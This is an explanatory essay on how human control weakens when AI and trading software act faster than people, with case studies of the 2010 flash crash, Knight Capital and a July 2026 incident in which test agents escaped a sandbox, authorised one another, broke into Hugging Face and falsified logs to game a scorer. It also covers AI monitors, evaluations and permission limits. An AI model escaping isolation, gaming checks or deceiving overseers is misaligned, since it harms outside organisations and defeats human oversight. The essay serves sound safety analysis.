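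A worker who waits for the boss loses working time equal to the length of the wait multiplied by the speed ratio. At ordinary speed, the boss's opinion on any fairly important question is worth an hour's wait. At a ratio of 50, the same hour takes up 50 hours of working time, so only a very important question is worth asking. The boss therefore makes a shrinking share of the decisions as the company speeds up, even if nobody's loyalty changes. This is the most valuable part of the thought experiment because it shows how people could lose control of a machine that was trying to serve them.

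Aguirre goes further and argues that superintelligence would make human control impossible or meaningless, even if its aims matched ours perfectly. For control to be meaningful, he says, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

The slow boss comparison doesn't establish that much. Speed most weakens the boss's ability to understand and override particular decisions. A spending limit set in advance still works during the night if the company's bank enforces it at the company's pace. The boss could also still close the firm, though perhaps months too late by the company's calendar. Aguirre's full argument relies on superintelligence thinking more deeply than people as well as faster. He also imagines a loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern that can answer one question a week, and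 asks whether the fern is truly in control. That example doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a fern couldn't manage the AI even if it could answer a question every second.

### Can people just slow the machine down?

Computers differ from the company in that people can pause them. People can switch a machine off overnight so that it does no work while they sleep, or run it for short periods and check the results before letting it continue. Suppose a machine with a speed ratio of 50 runs for 10 minutes, then stops for two hours while people examine its work. It completes 500 minutes of work every 130 minutes, so it is still nearly four times as fast as a person. If two hours is enough for a proper check, people can keep control and still get much of their work done sooner.

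Compulsory stops also affect fast systems more than slow ones. Luuk attributes his simulation's result to the fact that a very capable searcher wastes little time on useless experiments, so nearly every delay sets it back. An ordinary searcher might have spent much of the waiting time on dead ends anyway. A rule requiring a day's wait before each major step would therefore barely affect a human team but would take away most of a fast machine's lead.

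Pausing is also possible in practice. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company used the pause to tighten security and run more safety tests. The pause was expensive, but no customer depended on the run from hour to hour.

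Pausing a system already in use can be much harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares it to shutting off the power grid, which is more disruptive the more people rely on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may still have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to run essential services without it. A manager who knows that stopping the system will also close a hospital's pharmacy will want to be very sure before doing so, and the time spent making sure adds to d. The remedy is to arrange a way of working without the system in advance.

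An emergency stop, unlike a planned pause, depends on someone noticing that something is wrong, which is Wiener's point about ataxia. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, fears that the warning would come too late if AI developed very quickly. He thinks present methods of assessing risk are probably not good enough to detect when things start to go wrong, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano also expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people, and argues in the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. He worries partly that the agents might resist, which is an alignment problem that speed would make worse.

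### Don't people already control fast software and large firms?

The newsletter Understanding AI argues that battlefield AI will follow the same pattern as Waymo's self-driving taxis, which make second-by-second driving decisions without human approval. Generals would still decide where to fight and what kinds of target to attack. Similarly, executives at a healthy company set goals and constraints and leave other people to solve the problems, according to Fortune (2026). On this view, the slow chief executive's mistake was expecting to answer every question.

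The taxi can act fast and stay under human control because engineers can test its driving for years before they trust it, and the passenger's choice of destination doesn't go out of date every few seconds. Trading programs also act fast, and some have lost their owners a fortune within minutes. The division of labour is harder to maintain when the slow decisions depend on the fast ones. If machines can fight a whole battle in ten minutes, a general who needs an hour to reconsider the plan will choose the targets only once. One reader of Understanding AI objected that the argument assumes a limit to what AI can learn to do. Even if there is such a limit, generals will keep the strategic decisions only if the situation changes slowly enough for them to revise their plans.

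Large firms are weaker evidence than they seem, because they get a lot done by employing many people who each work at ordinary human speed. A plan that starts to go wrong in the morning has usually not gone much further by lunchtime. Outside checkers, such as auditors, journalists and judges, also think as fast as the people they are checking. Firms therefore provide no evidence about what happens when an AI works 50 times faster than everyone who might object to what it is doing.

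Fast machines could fill that gap by checking one another. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira reports that Craig Kaplan, who has designed intelligent systems since the 1980s, favours networks of AIs partly because they could check each other's work faster than humans can think. In the delay argument, an AI monitor that can pause another machine cuts d from an hour to perhaps a second. People could then take as long as they liked to investigate while the machine stayed paused.

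A machine monitor is the most promising answer to the problem of speed, but it makes people dependent on the monitor. They can't review its decisions in time either, so Wiener's condition now applies to the monitor's purpose. The condition is easier to meet here because a monitor that can only pause another machine has far fewer ways to cause harm, though it must still recognise trouble.

### When rivals will not wait

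The machine that stops for two hours after every ten minutes of work is still nearly four times as fast as a person, but a rival's machine that never stops is 13 times as fast as that. An operator who can accept being that far behind can keep control by pausing, but one who has to keep up with the rival will shorten or drop the checks, even if everyone involved would prefer to be careful.

AI companies are already in this position. Rodriguez points out that each week one of them holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it could relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats having enough time to intervene as one of the basic conditions of human control, and observes that "time is what the race does not allow". It calls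 this a choice, which is right in that nothing physically prevents the companies from waiting, but no single company can make that choice for all of them.

Competition therefore means that people can't simply pause or slow their machines unless their rivals have to pause too. It also weakens the comparison with firms and taxis, because a competitor that lets machines make the strategic decisions can act while others are still meeting. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how this reinforces itself, since once AI sets the pace of an operation, the people involved need more AI to keep up. An army that refused to use AI might keep its officers in charge but lose the war.

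Competitors are more likely to keep automatic checks than human ones, because a monitor that takes a second barely slows them down. But automatic checking may not be enough by itself. According to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to use AI monitoring to keep people in control, but his plan also needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

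Most users of AI are not in a race of this kind. A mathematician can wait a day for colleagues to check a machine's proof, and a city can test new traffic software for a month, with very little loss. The pressure is greatest in war, finance and the development of AI itself, where a short lead can be worth a great deal. Even there, competitors could pause without falling behind if the same rules bound them all. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed slowing research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Christiano also wants to slow down, but worries that AI companies are not yet secure enough to do it safely. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, someone with no reason to wait might steal the system or the methods for making it.

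## What has happened where machines outran the people in charge?

According to the delay argument, a fast machine can finish doing harm before anyone understands what is going wrong. Financial markets have the longest record of this, because programs there have traded with one another in fractions of a second for years. Since July 2026 there has also been a well-documented case involving AI agents.

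### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took almost five months to explain the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, judging by the release dates on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their summary, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), begins with a mutual fund that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices. The fund set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed an index of large American companies.

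The fund gave the job to a program instructed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared.

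| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price of the contracts falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computers pause trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
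| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

In a letter published by the SEC, the exchange reported that the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause, including 6 points in 5 milliseconds. No person could have reacted that quickly, and the pause was triggered by a rule already built into the exchange's software. It lasted five seconds, which is also too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong. At the pace of the previous 14 seconds, high-frequency traders could have traded nearly 10,000 contracts in that time. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward.

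CME Group, which runs the exchange, points out that the futures stopped falling at that moment, while share prices kept falling in markets without such a mechanism. CME was judging its own system, and the price might have turned then anyway. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose rapidly. So the program's instructions caused the crash only in combination with a nervous market and other programs that reacted to the same falling prices.

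In the stock market, some automatic pauses made things worse. At about 2:45, many trading firms' systems stopped by themselves so that staff could check what was happening. The staff had to consider whether the prices were errors, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms withdrew completely, while others went back to trading by hand and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. The futures exchange had stopped buyers and sellers together, but in the stock market many buyers stopped while sell orders kept arriving. With hardly anyone left to buy, some shares changed hands for a penny.

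The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Most of that value returned within minutes. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels. Someone who had sold at half the earlier price did not qualify and had to accept the loss. The exchanges could undo even this much only because trades are entries in records they can correct.

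### Do automatic trading halts work?

After the crash, the SEC introduced automatic pauses for every stock in the S&P 500, the index of large companies. Another rule halts the whole stock market after a steep fall. One morning in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, shares dropped 7% at the opening and trading stopped for 15 minutes, according to Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure*. The exchanges' own study, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), records four such halts that month.

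*Who Can Say No?* observes that exchanges set the level that triggers a halt while everyone is calm, so that nobody has to decide during a panic. The halt must also last long enough for whoever needs to respond. An advisory committee on the 2010 crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five seconds can break a loop between programs, but people who have just heard alarming news need longer to decide what their shares are worth.

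The evidence that halts improve markets more generally is mixed. Markets Media reported that trading stabilised after the March 2020 halt, but there was no similar market without a halt for comparison. Four halts in one month also show that a pause doesn't remove people's reasons for selling. Economists at the SEC studied the turbulent trading of 24 August 2015 by measuring the gap between the prices at which traders offered to buy and to sell. A wide gap makes trading expensive. For exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share, the gap was seven times as wide as over the next five trading days. It was wider for funds that had paused more often. The pauses may have frightened traders away, or the most troubled funds may have set off the most pauses. The economists did not find this pattern for options.

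### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, began sending orders that nobody wanted. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the SEC's order, a program for routing customers' orders still contained discontinued code. In the first 45 minutes of trading, it sent over 4 million orders to the market, an average of about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders.

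Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before it did any damage. According to the SEC, an internal system sent a group of them 97 automatic emails that identified an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them that day. The warning had not reached anyone in a form that called for action, the condition Wiener compared to ataxia.

In 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares and took on several billion dollars' worth of unintended positions. It lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million for each of those minutes. Finextra reported that prices in more than 140 stocks moved erratically and that a group of investors had to save the firm from bankruptcy before it merged with a competitor. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million for lacking safeguards that could have prevented the mistaken trades, the Los Angeles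 Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

A simple safeguard could have stopped the program without anyone diagnosing the fault. If Knight had set its system to stop after sending ten times as many orders as customers had placed, the limit for the 212 customer orders would have been 2,120. At its average rate, the program would have reached that limit in about a second and a half. Such a rule would sometimes stop legitimate trading, but a firm can recover from a short interruption much more easily than from a $460 million loss.

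### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike trading programs, which follow fixed rules, AI agents choose their own steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien describe the break-in in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

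The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

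| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another on a shared service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the later incident did not know how much it mattered |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
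| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Built a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI did not recognise what was happening |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the break-in within days |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected |
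| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack the next day |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having broad control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI took more than eight days from the first such command to realise that its own agents might be responsible. The first warning signs had appeared in late May, nearly eight weeks before that realisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

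METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, sent investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board, sent over 70,000 messages and files, and organised large joint projects. Around 700 took part in the attack. The attack slowed after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many ended then, but it was not to stop the attack, which OpenAI had not yet recognised.

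Agents also gave one another permission within minutes, without involving people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after recognising in its written reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A person watching the board would have had six minutes to understand the exchange and step in, but nobody was watching. Some other agents refused to take part.

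The damage was limited. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The company repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and access keys, but it could not reverse everything. The agents had downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data into public places. Deleting a public copy doesn't remove any copies that strangers have already made.

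### How defenders gain and fall behind

AI also sped up Hugging Face's defence. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first revealed the break-in, and that AI agents then analysed over 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But staff did not connect the alerts during the attack because the company's systems had not marked them as urgent enough, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the investigation. They blocked requests to examine the attackers' commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use a freely available model on its own computers.

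The ability that makes agents dangerous also helps people repair software. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the maker of the shared service the agents had abused later issued an update and credited OpenAI in its notes with finding eight flaws. But the order of events shows how hard it is to keep up with the agents. OpenAI reported one flaw to the maker on 6 July, after agents had used it, and blocked that route. Within days the agents were using a different, previously unknown flaw. On 19 July they used another, in the operating system of the machine they were running on. It was already public but still present on OpenAI's computer.

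Anyone who maintains software can fall behind in the same way. After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and then every user has to install it. If AI reports 100 flaws a month to a team that can fix 20, the backlog grows by 80 every month.

Large companies can fix software flaws much faster than volunteers can, and each fix permanently removes a flaw from every computer that installs it. If developers fix old flaws faster than they create new ones, software should eventually become safer than it was before AI.

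The danger is greatest between a flaw's discovery and its repair. A flaw known only to its finder and the maintainer does little harm during that time. Once attackers have models as good as the finder's, they can discover the same flaw and exploit it before the maintainer repairs it. Defenders benefit most from AI that finds flaws when they get it before attackers do and have enough people or machines to complete the repairs.

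### How much of the harm came from speed?

The cases involved faulty instructions and weak safeguards as well as speed. Imagining each case at human pace, with everything else unchanged, helps show how much speed contributed.

The faulty code at Knight would have been wrong at any speed, but the error became a disaster mostly because the code ran so fast. A clerk who sent one order every ten seconds, day and night, would have needed more than 460 days to send four million, and somebody would have stopped the clerk long before then.

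The flash crash is a less clear case. The same fund once took more than five hours to sell as many contracts as it sold in 20 minutes on 6 May. The earlier sale used people as well as programs, and the programs took account of price and time, so the two sales differed in instructions as well as speed. A program told to stop selling when the price collapsed might have avoided much of the trouble, however fast it ran. The market was also unusually nervous on 6 May.

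At OpenAI, speed mattered less than the failure to recognise the problem. If the agents had worked at a tenth of the speed, the 13 hours would have become about five and a half days, and they would still have finished before OpenAI connected them to the attack. Speed probably did matter for Hugging Face. According to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the intruders were inside its systems for about two and a half days. An attack ten times slower would still have been in its early stages when the company responded.

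No single agent was especially quick either. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over nearly 108 hours, an average of under three a minute for the whole group. The true number was higher, and the pace varied, but an energetic team of people could act about that often. In the terms used earlier, the agents' advantage was mostly in throughput. It came from their numbers, their persistence and the message board, which let each agent start from what the others had discovered.

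Weak isolation made the message board possible, and unsuitable tasks gave the agents a reason to use it. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task as intended. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

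OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is optimistic, because the company improved the monitoring knowing what the agents had done. But it suggests that the delay was avoidable, and that people were slow largely because no system was monitoring these agents' reasoning.

### How far do these cases apply to more capable systems?

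Unlike the trading programs of 2010, which could not look for a way around the pause, the agents of 2026 looked for ways around obstacles. When OpenAI's repairs wiped their first message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A stop that works on today's programs may therefore only delay a system that can plan. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in September 2026 a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reached a similar conclusion, that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

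The incident is also weak evidence of how often such things will happen. The agents ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' models. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI was testing its own product, but a large difference is plausible. The test covered present models, and a more capable one might find ways around the protections.

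This case also doesn't show whether a more capable system would hide its actions from people. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Even weeks after the events, the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

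Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. One reason to take her warning seriously is that people can learn only from incidents they discover. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 records of past tests.

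## How can slower people monitor and limit a faster machine?

OpenAI took more than eight days to realise that its own agents might have broken into Hugging Face. People can't think fifty times faster in an emergency, but they can do much of the slow work at another time. They can test a model before anyone relies on it, set software to watch it while it runs, and decide in advance what it may not do without permission. Some of these methods depend on human speed much more than others.

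### Testing a model before release

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, to determine whether its developer must add safeguards or delay release. Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or making another model train faster, and compare the results with a level of ability that the developer considers dangerous. Human slowness does little harm at this stage if the model is properly isolated, because people can spend weeks studying the results while the model is on hold.

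Isolation can fail, though, as it did in July 2026, and companies use new models for their own research before they sell them. OpenAI therefore distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it still described in May as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The company does not deploy a model with a High level of ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

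In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI does not wait for proof, and when it announced a result of this kind, it had found only that it could not rule out Critical ability. This standard is sensible because the alternative is to wait until a model has carried out a serious attack.

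Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model can do AI research have saturated, meaning that the strongest models score so high that the tests can no longer be used to distinguish between them. A score that high shows that a model can do the hardest task in the test, but not how much more it can do. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out dangerous research ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

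Replacing the tests is slow. To learn whether a model can do a month of a researcher's work, someone has to devise tasks of that length and may have to pay people to do them for comparison. By the time the test is ready, the company may have a better model.

### When is AI research going too fast?

The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are especially important because crossing them would leave less time for every other test. Anthropic and OpenAI both define these thresholds by what the AI can do and by how fast progress has become, and meeting either definition counts as crossing the threshold.

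| | Anthropic | OpenAI's Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | AI is a superhuman research scientist |
| Pace | Progress is twice as fast, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | AI brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year, the company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling what researchers get done may produce less than twice the progress, so it isn't the same as doubling the pace.

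Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Progress must also seem likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect an intelligence explosion. But if the overall pace stayed the same, a company could hand more and more of its research to machines without crossing the threshold, and its staff would understand less and less of the work.

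OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, which a model reaches when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company's Critical threshold for pace would come too late. Six months at five times the old pace produces two and a half years' worth of progress, and the post estimates that about three years' worth could build up before the threshold was met. It adds that OpenAI has not precisely defined a generation of models and that no outsider checked GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, in this category.

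These criticisms of the pace threshold are sound. The ability threshold could be met sooner, but no agreed test exists for a superhuman research scientist. The post instead proposes halting development when METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, reaches two months. That threshold would be clearer, although measuring it would require tasks that take people two months.

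### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found the company had made as much progress on standard tests in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best estimate as a doubling of the pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for that figure from the public version.

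METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's private figures implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that it had not yet doubled. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can tell 1.97 from 2. A company can use a threshold like this to judge roughly when to start worrying, but not as an exact trigger like the price at which an exchange halts trading.

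In October, Anthropic warned investors in the documents for its stock market listing that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened. The main evidence of an acceleration is how well finished models perform, which improves only after the research behind it is over. On 9 November, the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. A day later, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

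Acting on a forecast is the right response to evidence that arrives late, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts. Zinner points out that the company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it.

Crossing the line does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical work on AI development and uses AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' aims, and public reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company makes these commitments regardless of what its competitors do, but they are commitments to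 pursue goals, which the company can revise.

Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry. It says a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that not even a hostile state could steal its models, that not even its own chief executive could misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. But it says it can't promise to meet this standard alone. It commits to delaying its work only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its leading competitors have shown that they can contain the risk and it has not yet matched them.

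Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it was confident the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. For now, crossing the threshold changes what the company must record and report much more than how fast it may develop AI.

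### Why people can't approve every step

Tests before release can't cover everything an agent might do, because people use agents for jobs that nobody has spelled out step by step. Many developers therefore make agents ask for permission as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these requests protect people less than they seem to, because overseeing an agent gradually makes a person worse at it.

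Users who are asked to approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, they would have to follow the agent's reasoning, plan, choice of tools and previous actions, all while the agent keeps producing more. Instead they take shortcuts, as when experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it has passed its tests. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

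Operators also lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a machine does more by itself, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI may be an example.

Mitchell and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation. But *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a review of 130 studies, similarly concludes that human oversight breaks down when work moves fast and its results are hard to interpret, and that tired reviewers end up approving whatever they are shown.

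Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers add deliberate pauses at important moments, and that employers rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep them in practice. These measures can help someone who faces ten serious decisions a day, but they aren't enough for the number of decisions that agents now make.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Spending 30 seconds checking each decision would take over 8 million hours, which is a month of full-time work for more than 50,000 people. Even if the company could hire that many, the agents would spend most of their time waiting for approval.

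### AI watching AI

Anthropic uses AI monitors instead. One checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Another system reviews agents' work afterwards, so it can notice behaviour that builds up slowly or involves several agents. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

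People can examine fifty cases a week carefully. The monitor that blocks actions in advance also gives them time that, according to the delay argument, they would otherwise lack. This is a large improvement on what OpenAI had in July, when nobody was watching the agents' message board.

But people have to rely on the monitors to choose the right fifty. The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. If one decision in a million were dangerous, there would have been about 1,000 dangerous decisions in August, and a monitor that caught 99% of them would have missed ten. Monitors can also share the weaknesses of the systems they watch. Amin and colleagues warn of AI evaluators that make the same mistakes and so give one another false confidence. A company can reduce this risk by using different kinds of monitor, such as one that reads an agent's written reasoning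 and another that sees only its actions.

Another kind of monitor examines the model's internal activity. It draws on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they produce its behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into ordinary text was working better, and tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors the company already runs. These monitors are useful because they might reveal an aim that an agent never writes down, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

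OpenAI has extended its monitoring since the summer. It reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra and every run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. Outside tests of such monitoring, including one described in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), have found real weaknesses, but also reasons to think current models would struggle to exploit them.

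Monitors will likely have more to check as agents take on more responsibility. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude, with people supervising, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to 26% in August. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company does not currently expect Claude to be able to design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. AI monitors can work fast enough, but people still have to understand enough of the research to know what the monitors should look for.

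### Limits that don't need a fast human

Some safeguards, such as trading halts, need no judgement at the moment of danger. Narrow permissions are more widely useful. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and the bank refuses any payment over $500, any payment to an unknown supplier and anything beyond a total of $5,000 a day. Even if the agent attempted a thousand payments a second, the company could lose no more than $5,000 that day.

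Luuk makes permissions central to his advice on governing AI. He argues that what a system can do depends on its intelligence, its knowledge and the actions open to it. Even a stupid system can have a huge effect if it has wide permissions, as happened at Knight Capital, whereas a brilliant one that cannot act or communicate has almost no effect. He therefore recommends limiting what a system may do and how much damage any single action can cause, and keeping dangerous knowledge and secrets out of its reach. These limits apply to systems of any ability, so they can be set without first deciding whether a system is superintelligent.

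Required approvals are a third kind of limit. In the digital setting of Luuk's simulation, the superintelligent searcher was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When ten key steps needed an approval that took extra time, its advantage fell to 2.8. If the approvals delayed both searchers equally, the arithmetic would look roughly like this:

| Searcher | Time without approvals | Time with approvals | Increase |
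|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 124 | 37% |
| Superintelligent | 10.5 | 44 | 320% |

Approvals made less difference in the physical setting, where tests were already slow. They cut the superintelligent searcher's advantage over one that chose almost at random from 82 to 43 there, and from 77 to 18 in the digital setting. Approvals are therefore most effective in work done entirely on computers, where fast machines are most dangerous.

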